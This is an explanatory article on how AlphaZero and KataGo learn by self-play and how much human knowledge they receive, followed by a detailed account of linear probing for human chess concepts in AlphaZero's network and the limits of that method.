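# Human strategic concepts in Go and chess programs that learned by self-play

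## How self-play programs learn, and what human knowledge they still receive

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games it plays against copies of itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, applies much the same method to Go.

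Over centuries of play, people have developed many strategic concepts, such as king safety in chess and the life and death of groups of stones in Go. Programs that learned without human examples can help test whether such concepts come from the games themselves or from the people who play them. Some researchers have looked for human concepts inside the programs' neural networks. Others have trained opponents that beat the Go program KataGo by exploiting its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones, which amateurs judge correctly. Interpreting either kind of evidence requires knowing what the programs learn from and how much human knowledge they receive from sources other than game records.

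Game programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a score (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used it with an evaluation function written by people. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, instead used neural networks that had first learned from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games in 2017, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

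### The network

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and computes a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the game's result. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the dimensions of the chess network.

The input is a block of 8×8×119 numbers, like a stack of 119 chessboards with a number on each square. Twelve boards show where the pieces stand, with one board for each type of piece on each side. The board for enemy knights, for example, has a one on every square that holds an enemy knight and a zero elsewhere. Two more boards record whether the position has occurred before. These fourteen boards are repeated for each of the seven preceding half-moves, which brings the total to 112. The last seven boards hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters.

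These numbers pass through 20 residual blocks. Each block takes the output of the block before it, computes a correction, adds the correction and sets any negative result to zero:

output = max(0, input + correction(input))

The correction comes from two convolutions, operations that compute new numbers for each square from the old numbers of that square and its eight neighbors. Every block outputs 8×8×256 (16,384) numbers, called activations. Researchers look for chess concepts in these activations. After the twentieth block, one small set of operations (a "head") computes the policy and another computes the value. The policy head covers 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, though most of these moves are illegal in any given position.

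### The search

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. The search builds a tree of future positions one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and steps down the tree, and at every position it follows the move c with the highest score

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions found so far beneath the move, P(c) is the move's policy probability, N(c) is the number of passes that have gone through it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant k sets the weight of the second term. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) uses 1.1 for KataGo. When a pass reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path with the new value.

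Suppose the search has made 100 passes and values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6, 80 passes and an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.18. Move B has a probability of 0.05, four passes and an average value of 0.05. Its score is 0.05 + 1.1 × 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.16, so the search tries A next. If further analysis lowered A's average to 0.07, B would have the higher score. The search therefore concentrates on moves with high policy probabilities, but it turns to others when the average values of those moves fall.

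In match play, the program usually chooses the move that its search passed through most often. The positions the search examines before each move are counted as visits, and the program plays better with more of them.

### The training loop

Training begins with random parameters, so the first policies and values are noise. The program plays games against itself, with 800 simulations (passes of the search) per move in the chess setup of McGrath and colleagues, and stores the positions. For each stored position it keeps two training targets. One is the distribution of visits over the available moves, which the policy should learn to predict. The other is the final result of the game, which the value should learn to predict. Wu writes the quantity that training minimizes for KataGo, before some additions described below, as

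L = −a · Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + b · ‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and ẑ the network's prediction of it, π is the search's distribution over moves and π̂ the policy, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The first term is large when the network gave a low probability to what happened, the second when it gave low probabilities to moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the parameters small, and a and b are constants.

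The self-play loop works because search chooses better moves than the policy does alone. A move that the policy rates highly may lose material three moves later. Search reveals this, and training shifts the policy towards the corrected judgment. The next games start from a better policy, so the same amount of search finds better moves. The only firm outside information comes from the rules, which determine who has won.

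McGrath and colleagues trained their network for one million steps, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero. Each step used 4,096 positions from a store of the most recent million. After every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and switched self-play to the newer version. To keep the games varied, they mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. They also had the program choose its first thirty half-moves at random, favoring moves that the search had visited more often.

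That noise matters because the loop can reinforce its own errors. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, the tactic drops out of the self-play games, the training data then support the low estimate, and the policy's probability for the move falls towards zero. According to KataGo's documentation of its training methods, noise alone does not prevent this. The documentation shows a position in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%. Under the formula above, a move with so small a probability gets almost no bonus, so the search may never try it.

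KataGo follows the same loop, with changes that let it learn with less computation. Wu's main 2019 run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. It used about a fiftieth of the computation of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Part of the reduction comes from varying the depth of search. Each game provides only one noisy result for training the value prediction, however many moves it has, so KataGo plays most moves quickly to finish more games and runs a full search on the remaining quarter. Only the fully searched moves become training data. Wu also added global pooling, layers that summarize the whole board and feed the summary back to every point, because convolutions alone pass information only between neighboring points.

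### Chess and Go ideas

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, usually counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so trading a rook for a bishop loses two points. King safety is how well the king is protected from attack, for example by its own pawns standing in front of it. Mobility is the pieces' freedom to move. A bishop shut in behind its own pawns is worth less than one on an open diagonal, although both count as 3 in material. Programmers wrote formulas for all three concepts into conventional chess programs such as Stockfish 8. AlphaZero contains no such formulas, so McGrath and colleagues could use Stockfish's scores to check AlphaZero for these human concepts.

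In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Once placed, stones do not move. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent captures it and takes it off the board. At the end, players score one point for each grid point they occupy or surround, and White typically receives 7.5 extra points for moving second.

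A single white stone on D4 has four liberties, the empty points C4, E4, D3 and D5. Black plays C4, D3 and E4 while White plays elsewhere. The white stone now has one liberty and is in atari, meaning Black can capture it on the next move by playing D5. If White plays D5 first, the two white stones form one group with three liberties (C5, E5 and D6) and are out of immediate danger.

If Black has an extra stone on C5, White's run to D5 gives the group only two liberties, and Black plays D6 to put it back in atari. White runs to E5 and again has two liberties. Black blocks at F5, and the chase, called a ladder, continues as a staircase across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, White loses the whole group, but a white stone in its path can save the group. A person can follow a ladder easily because every move is forced, yet the outcome may depend on a single stone on the far side of the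 board.

An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill the outside liberties and then play into the eye, which removes the last liberty. Two separate eyes prevent this, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties and the group would still have a liberty in the other. Liveness is the more general property of whether a group can avoid capture against best play. Most groups in the middle of a game have no finished eyes, so a player has to judge whether two eyes are still possible. Sometimes two groups without eyes surround each other, and the one that runs out of liberties first is captured.

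### What "without human games" leaves in

AlphaZero learned without game records, opening theory, piece values or any formula for a good position. It was given the rules, which it needs to generate legal moves and score finished games. In chess, its network receives an 8×8 board with a separate layer for each type of piece, turned so that the player to move is always on the same side. The network's convolutions apply the same operations everywhere on the board, which builds in the assumption that a local pattern means something similar wherever it occurs. People chose the input format, the convolutional design and the training settings.

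None of these inputs directly represents a strategic concept, but some concepts are easier to compute from them than others. Material is a weighted count of the 1s on the piece layers. King safety is much harder to compute because it depends on how pieces, pawns and squares relate to one another, so finding it inside the network is stronger evidence of learning than finding material.

KataGo receives more human knowledge. Wu lists 18 inputs for each point on the board, and ordinary code computes half of them from the position before the network runs.

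| Layers | What they mark | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points that are on the board, since board size varies | Position and rules |
| 2 | Own stones, opposing stones | Position and rules |
| 1 | Points where the rule against repeating a position forbids a move | Position and rules |
| 5 | The last five moves | Position and rules |
| 3 | Stones with one, two or three liberties | Go knowledge |
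| 3 | Stones capturable in a ladder, now and one and two turns ago | Go knowledge |
| 1 | Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder | Go knowledge |
| 2 | Areas that are safe for either player even if the opponent could move without limit | Go knowledge |

With the ladder layers, the network doesn't have to do a calculation that is hard for it. KataGo's author writes in the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released* that the network should never mistake the status of a direct ladder when it has these layers. The safe areas in the last row are a strict and partial version of liveness, because they cover only groups that need no further defense. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that KataGo's modifications protect it from some known weaknesses of earlier Go networks.

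A second addition is extra training targets. Besides the result, KataGo's network predicts the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. Wu argues that a loss alone gives the network little information. If a player misjudged one corner and lost, the result doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership target produces a large error in that corner. The labels come from KataGo's own finished games, so they contain no human judgment. The human contribution is the decision that ownership is worth predicting. According to the training history on KataGo's project page, that idea came out of earlier experiments with networks trained on professional games.

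Wu measured the effect of these additions in training runs of about two days. KataGo needed 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength without the ownership and score targets, and 1.55 times as long without the hand-made layers and two small endgame shortcuts. Such help speeds up learning, but AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without it.

The third addition is the choice of starting positions, which changed over the years in KataGo. In the 2019 run, every position came from the program's own play rather than from human games. Wu added variety with handicap games and with openings in which the program had to choose among a few random moves, so that KataGo could handle the odd positions that human amateurs produce.

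The next run lasted until June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, the program used no outside data in the first 117 days of training and experimented with it in the last 40. Human and other external data, at a rate varying between 5% and 10% according to KataGo's release notes *Experimental Neural Nets*, supplied starting positions for self-play games, or "hint" positions in which the search had to look more deeply at a particular unexpected move. KataGo then played on by itself, and all training targets still came from its own search and results. The starting positions didn't include a judgment of who was winning, and although the hints suggested a move to consider, the search could still reject it.

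These networks were no stronger in play against themselves, and in some cases perhaps slightly weaker, but the developers kept using outside data. The current run, which uses computing power from volunteers, resumed from the end of the 2020 run. According to the project's description, outside data helps mildly against some opponents and noticeably in analyzing human games, but is unnecessary for top-level play. In December 2022 the developers began adding hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions at first, and that the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. One KataGo network learned directly from human games to predict human moves, but KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists it separately from the networks of the main run.

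A side experiment from 2019 suggests that a program can learn a good deal from starting positions alone. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a week of extra training for KataGo on a problem from a Japanese collection of 1713. It is by reputation the hardest Go problem ever composed, and earlier programs had almost completely failed to understand it. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem or from variations on it, many of them taken from human solutions. KataGo received no human evaluations or recommended moves, yet it rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, including one very strange move that appeared only in the last days. It also proposed a few improvements. Ordinary self-play had not led KataGo to these ideas, but there was no control run, so one cannot separate the effect of the human variations from that of concentrated practice.

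### Why these programs are a useful test

When researchers find a human concept inside a neural network, the network may have copied it from its training data. McGrath and colleagues mention units in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or snow, and traces of grammar in language models. Those networks learned from human-labelled images or human writing, which already contained the concepts. They also performed below human level, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that simpler systems may be easier to interpret. Neither objection applies to AlphaZero, which learned without human data and, together with its search, plays far better than any person. If its activations track king safety, the copying explanation is much weaker. More likely, the concept helps to win games, or the form of the input makes it easy to compute.

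KataGo is a less clean test because of the human help it receives. Finding liberties or ladders inside its network would show very little, because the input already contains them. But a concept missing from KataGo is more informative than the same gap in AlphaZero would be, because KataGo had more help. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked came from the volunteer run, so it had the liberty and ladder inputs, the ownership targets and some starting positions from outside self-play, and it still misjudged ring-shaped groups.

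## How a linear probe tests a network for a chess concept

Each block of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into 16,384 unlabeled activations. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to test whether these activations contain human concepts such as king safety. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are fitted so that the sum comes as close as possible to the concept's value over many example positions. If the probe also predicts king safety in new positions, the activations contain information about king safety that a weighted sum can extract. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network's own parameters, so the network learns nothing about human chess from it.

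### Concepts and positions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function c that assigns a number to a position. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take whole-number or continuous values. Under this definition, "king safety" means whatever a particular piece of code computes, which may differ from what a grandmaster means by it.

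Most of the strategic concepts are sub-scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. The king safety sub-score, for example, depends on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king and on how well pawns shelter the king. Stockfish computes versions of the sub-scores for different sides and phases of the game, which gives 93 concepts. McGrath and colleagues focus on the difference between the two sides' scores, adjusted for the phase. They chose this old version of Stockfish because earlier writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's.

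The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, most of them more specific. Some record whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, whether a player can capture the enemy queen, or how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighboring file. Another is the material count, with the usual piece values.

The positions come from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 positions for fitting the probes, 30,000 for validation (choosing a setting of the fit) and 30,000 for the final test. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the feature, which left as few as 50,363 training positions. They drew single positions rather than whole games, so a test position can come from the same game as a training position and closely resemble it. This may slightly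 inflate the scores of features that change slowly, such as pawn structure, but it should affect all layers and checkpoints similarly.

Every checkpoint was tested on the same set of human games from ChessBase. AlphaZero's self-play positions changed as the program improved, so if each checkpoint had supplied its own test games, a rising score might have reflected different positions rather than a different network. But the scores describe the network only on the kind of position that people reach. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, found features in the program's games that human games lack, and probes fitted to ChessBase positions reveal little about how the network handles those features.

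### Fitting the probe

For a concept with a continuous value, the probe's prediction is

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes this sum x through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and a result above 0.5 counts as a yes. In both cases the fit minimizes

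(1/N) · Σ (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ| + λ · |b|

The first term is the average squared error over the N training positions. The rest is the L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights. The constant λ sets its strength. McGrath and colleagues used the validation positions to choose λ for each probe, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts and from 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts.

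Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples. In an extreme case from *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted unpenalized probes to an image-recognition network, using 100 images for each of 148 concepts such as "car" and "horse". Every probe classified all its training images correctly, but the probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

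The L1 penalty counters this by setting many weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse, so it uses only a small part of the 16,384 activations. Suppose a probe has only one activation, scaled so that its average square is 1, and the best weight without a penalty is a. The fit then minimizes (w − a)² + λ|w|. The solution is w = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and w = 0 if a lies between −λ/2 and λ/2. With λ = 0.01, an activation with a = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.295, and one with a = 0.004 gets a weight of 0. A penalty on the squared weight would shrink the smaller weight but not make it zero.

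However, if several activations rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep an arbitrary one and discard the others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) discusses this known problem for language models. A good sparse probe shows that a few activations are enough to predict the concept, but the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a new probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. They could not reuse one probe throughout because a network can rearrange its activations as it trains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Two checkpoints can therefore have equal probe scores even if different activations carry the concept at each.

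### Scoring the probe

For continuous concepts the score is r², computed on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the average value of the concept. The upper sum is the probe's squared error, and the lower sum is the squared error of always guessing the average. Suppose a king safety concept has these values in five invented positions.

| Position | Concept value | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
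|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | | 1.75 | 10 |

The average value is 1, and r² is 1 − 1.75/10, or 0.825. This means the probe's total squared error is 82.5% lower than it would be if the probe guessed the average for every position. Because errors are squared, large misses count heavily. If the probe had predicted 4 instead of 1 for position E, with the other four predictions unchanged, the total error would have been 10.75 and r² would have fallen to −0.075, slightly worse than guessing the average.

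For yes/no concepts McGrath and colleagues use a normalized accuracy:

s = 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1

Half of the test positions contain the feature, so guessing gives s = 0, and 90% correct answers give s = 0.8. Without this balance, a probe could score well on a rare feature by always predicting that it is absent. But the balance also makes the probe look more reliable than it would be in ordinary play. Suppose a feature occurs in 20 of 1,000 positions and the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the feature is present and when it is absent. The probe correctly identifies 18 of the 20 positions that contain the feature, but it also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 that don't.

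### What to compare the score with

A probe's score on a trained network means little without a baseline, so McGrath and colleagues also fitted the same kind of probe directly to the network's input. A probe for the plain piece count scores very well on the input, because the count is already a weighted sum of the input. For a more complex concept, a higher score in a later layer than on the input suggests that the network has partly computed the concept.

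A layer can put existing information about the position into a form that a simple probe can use. It cannot add information that the input lacked, because it computes its activations from the layer before. This limit is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. McGrath and colleagues compare the change of form with scrambling the pixels of an image. If the scrambling can be reversed, all the information is still there, but a person can no longer recognize the picture.

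Consider an endgame in which each side has one bishop. Players care whether the two bishops move on squares of the same color, because with bishops on opposite colors the game is more often a draw. Let x be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let y be the same for Black's bishop. Each of these is a simple sum over the light squares of one input board. The concept "same color" is 1 when x and y are equal. If the four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of x and y predicts the concept better than its average does, so r² is 0. Now suppose that a layer of the network also computes

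h = max(0, x + y − 1)

which is 1 only when both bishops are on light squares. The concept then equals 1 − x − y + 2h in all four cases, and r² rises to 1. The position contains the same information as before, but a linear probe can now extract it. In the 2022 version of their study, McGrath and colleagues connect this idea to a measure called predictive V-information, the information available to an observer with limited means. For an observer restricted to weighted sums, it is proportional to the r² of the best such sum.

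An untrained network can also produce useful combinations like h. Its random parameters mix the inputs in thousands of ways, and some of the mixtures may help a probe by chance. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared probes on a network that designs molecules with probes on an untrained copy. The untrained copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every chemical property, even though only the trained network could design good molecules. For drug-likeness, the untrained copy scored 0.581 and the trained network scored 0.586.

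McGrath and colleagues also have this comparison, because their first checkpoint has random parameters. For many concepts, scores are low at that checkpoint and rise only later in training, so chance mixtures don't explain the later scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stricter comparison with many random copies of the network, 100 in one experiment. The spread among the copies shows how large a difference chance alone could produce. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run but report no such spread. This omission matters more for small gains than for scores that rise from near zero to a high value.

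Their remaining control replaces the concept with a random number for each position. Probes fitted to these numbers scored zero everywhere on the test positions. McGrath and colleagues include this control to show that the probes pick up specific concepts and cannot separate arbitrary points. It is a weak test, though, because a random number has no connection with the position, so no probe could predict it for a new one. The control can expose a faulty procedure, such as test positions leaking into the training set, but comparisons with the raw input and the untrained network are much harder tests to pass.

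### What a high score leaves open

A probe may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that testing on held-out positions cannot establish which of the two the network computes, because the accompanying feature can predict the concept there too. In their data, one activation in the first block depends only on squares near e4, yet over a large set of grandmaster games it tends to be higher when rooks are in the corners, on a1 and a8. It responds to a formation of pieces that occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks have usually not moved. A probe could use this activation to help predict where the rooks are, although it receives no information from the corners.

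Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies on such correlations. They took images without a car that their car probe had wrongly classified as containing one, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. They did the same for the other concepts. The second probes reached 74% accuracy without any examples of the target concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. For cars, both probes appeared to respond to roads and vegetation. A chess probe trained on 100,000 positions is far less likely to pick up a chance correlation than an image probe trained on 100 images, but more data of the same kind can't remove a correlation that holds throughout human chess.

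It can help to test a probe on a different kind of position from those it was fitted on. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes on ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Accuracy for knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns. Other explanations also fit, since probes fitted on Chess960 positions reached only 72.5%, and the whole Chess960 set had just 240 positions. The result shows that a probe's score can depend heavily on the positions used, and McGrath and colleagues tested theirs only on ordinary human games.

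Low scores are also hard to interpret, partly because of the sparsity penalty. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a capturable queen with a positive activation on the queen's square. To detect the queen wherever it stands, a probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares. The penalty may leave weights only on the squares where queens are most often in danger, so the probe would miss capturable queens elsewhere even though the network has the information. They suggest that this may especially affect pawn concepts, and that more flexible probes might help. But they preferred a simple probe because one that is too flexible could compute the concept on its own.

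Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend summing each kind of activation over all positions in the image before fitting the probe. In AlphaZero this would leave 256 weights per layer instead of 16,384. It would suit the queen example, where only the presence of the danger matters, but not features whose location matters, because summing discards location.

Even without a sparsity penalty, a low score would be only weak evidence that the network does not represent the property. It shows that a linear probe cannot extract the property at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, but the information may be there in a nonlinear form. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a linear probe can fail even when the network encodes its features linearly, if the network packs many of them into overlapping combinations of activations. The same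 paper warns that a high score can also mislead, because the property may be one of a great many things that a probe could extract from a rich mixture of the inputs and may have little to do with how the network organizes positions. It recommends checking whether the property accounts for much of the variation in the activations and whether the probe still works under other conditions.

Using Stockfish as the standard adds another ambiguity, because its threats score combines the threats on the board with a judgment of how much each one matters. If a probe predicts this score poorly, the network may not compute the threats, or it may compute them and value them differently. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is arbitrary, since another engine, another version of Stockfish or a grandmaster would give different values. They partly addressed this by also probing for narrower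 facts that involve no judgment, such as whether a player can capture the queen. They also examined the positions where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's total score were furthest off. Many were in the middle of a queen exchange, so at least some of the errors reflect a systematic difference between the programs.

There is no value of r² above which a concept counts as represented. McGrath and colleagues instead compare scores, and they regard a sharp rise between layers or checkpoints as better evidence than any single score. This is a reasonable way to study when and where information becomes available, but it doesn't establish how much of a concept the network represents when r² levels off at, say, 0.6. The unexplained variance could come from noise, a limitation of the probe, or a class of positions that the network handles in its own way.

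Finally, a probe shows only a correlation, and the network may not use the information when it chooses a move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied another chess network, Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. The paper used positions in which the network chooses a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. But the network chose the best move only 14% of the time at ratings below 1200, compared with 89% at 1800–1999.

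The gap may well be smaller in AlphaZero, whose training rewards only good play, than in Maia-2, which learned from human games to reproduce human mistakes. Probes alone cannot measure the gap. One would also have to change the concept in a position and observe the effect on the network's choice, which is difficult in chess because concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. One could change the network's activations directly instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play and make the later layers' output meaningless.

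## Which chess concepts AlphaZero represents, and in which layers

McGrath and colleagues fitted probes to the fully trained AlphaZero network and could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. The probes' scores are typically low on the raw input, climb quickly over the first blocks and level off after about the tenth of the twenty blocks, though several concepts don't follow this pattern.

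| Concept | What it measures | Probe score across the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| Queen capture | Whether the player to move can take the enemy queen | Rises over the first blocks to a high level |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | High, and rises through the whole network |
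| Threats | Stockfish's score for undefended pieces and similar dangers | Relatively low; peaks early, then falls |
| Stockfish material | Difference in piece values, which vary with the phase of the game | Peaks early, then falls |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight | Peaks early, then falls |
| One side's piece count | Total of the usual 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 points | High everywhere, even on the input |
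| Difference in piece count | One side's total minus the other's | Rises with depth |
| Pawns on the bishop's color | Own pawns on squares of the same color as the player's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

### Total score, king safety and mobility

Stockfish 8's total score combines all of its sub-scores. From 64,000 training steps on, a probe of AlphaZero's activations after ten blocks predicts this score with less than a quarter of the squared error of always guessing the average. McGrath and colleagues call this surprisingly accurate.

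But the total depends mostly on material. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) used Shapley values to measure how much each term contributes to the hand-written evaluation of a later version, Stockfish 14.1. A Shapley value averages a term's contribution over all combinations of the other terms. Material accounted for 57% of the variation, and adding two other terms that depend at least partly on material raised the share to about 80%. King safety accounted for 9% and mobility for less than 4%. The AlphaZero study used a different version and different positions, but if the proportions are similar, a probe could pass 0.75 with no information about king safety.

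King safety and mobility therefore need separate probes. McGrath and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers in the text, and report that r² for both concepts rises sharply during training. Neither concept is a simple count of pieces, so the rise suggests that the network learned to do part of the calculation.

A middling score is harder to interpret, because a network can evaluate king safety well without matching Stockfish's formula. Pálsson and Björnsson found an example in Stockfish, which has used a small neural network for evaluation since version 12. They fitted probes to the network's input and first hidden layer. The probes predicted material well, but their predictions for king safety and threats agreed poorly with the scores from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function. However, in the positions they inspected where the network and the hand-written function clearly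 favored opposite sides, the network's evaluations of attacks on the king were more realistic. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network had found a different and more effective way of evaluating king safety. They did not probe its deeper layers, so something closer to the human formula could still appear there.

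### Threats

Scores for check, queen capture and Stockfish's threats all increase over AlphaZero's first blocks. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network works out possible moves step by step in those blocks. The threats score stays lower than the other two, either because AlphaZero values threats differently from Stockfish or because the sparsity penalty hides some of the information. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty is at least partly responsible, because they can accurately predict narrower facts such as queen captures. Those predictions rule out the possibility that AlphaZero overlooks threats, but they seem compatible with either explanation.

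The mate threat is the most demanding of these concepts, because detecting it requires working out what the opponent could do if the player to move did nothing. The probe's score for it keeps rising into the last blocks, long after the scores for most other concepts have leveled off. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the policy being trained to match the search's move probabilities. Those probabilities already reflect the opponent's replies, so the policy can match them only by accounting for some of those replies. They conclude that the network itself computes at least one move ahead and does not leave this entirely to the search.

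Pálsson and Björnsson question the role of the policy in this account. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions and has no policy to learn, but it also recognizes forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, so value training alone can evidently teach a network to spot tactics. One could also describe a threatened mate as a static pattern, in which an enemy piece attacks a square next to the king and the king has no escape. A probe cannot show whether AlphaZero recognizes such patterns or looks ahead to the mating move, so testing look-ahead directly requires other experiments.

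### Material and pawns

A probe predicts one side's piece count almost perfectly from every layer, including the input, and at every point in training. The difference between the two sides' counts becomes predictable only after training, and more so in deeper layers, although it should be just as easy to predict because it is one count minus the other. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of their probes, and rough arithmetic supports their explanation.

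To compute the material difference exactly from the input, a probe needs a weight of 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, and weights of 3, 3, 5 and 9 for knights, bishops, rooks and queens on all 64 squares. It needs the same weights with a minus sign for the enemy's pieces. The absolute weights add up to 2 × (48 + 64 × 20), or 2,656, so with λ at its lowest setting of 0.003, the penalty is about 8. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, guessing the average gives a mean squared error of only 6.25 and no penalty, so the exact probe does worse than guessing. One side's count needs half the weights, so its penalty is about 4, but the count can fall from 39 points to single digits over a game. If its standard deviation is 10, guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 100, and the penalty hardly matters.

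The improvement with depth therefore suggests that the trained network uses the locations of the pieces to compute who is ahead, and concentrates the difference in a few activations, where a sparse probe can read it.

Pawn concepts are overrepresented among the concepts that score poorly. Some have low scores even at their peak, and a few concepts stay near zero in every layer and at every checkpoint. One poorly scoring concept is the number of pawns on the bishop's color. Chess players care about this number because a bishop has fewer squares to move to when its own side's pawns stand on its color, and Stockfish deducts points for such pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty contributes here too, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

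Another difficulty is that a pawn on a light square adds to this count only if the bishop moves on light squares, so no fixed weight for that square can be right in both cases. The network would first have to combine the bishop's square color with the pawns' locations. AlphaZero may never do this, which would mean that self-play did not produce a concept people use. But a sparse probe can also miss information that the network contains, so the failures are weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks human ideas about pawns.

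### Why some scores fall in later blocks

For threats, Stockfish's material and imbalance, the score of a well-trained network peaks in an early block and then drops steeply. The later blocks may discard the information once they have used it, or they may keep it in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Either could happen in a residual block. The block adds a correction to each activation, and a negative correction can cancel the activation completely. If no other activation holds the same information, the network loses that information.

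In an invented example of re-encoding, an early activation equals 5 + t, where t is a threat score between −5 and 5. A later block keeps this form in open positions but switches to 5 − t in closed ones, and a second activation records whether the position is open. A threat score of 2 then appears as 7 in an open position and 3 in a closed one. The two activations together still determine t exactly. But if open and closed positions are equally common, and threat scores average zero with the same spread in both, no weighted sum of the two activations predicts t better than always guessing its average, so the probe's r² falls from 1 to 0.

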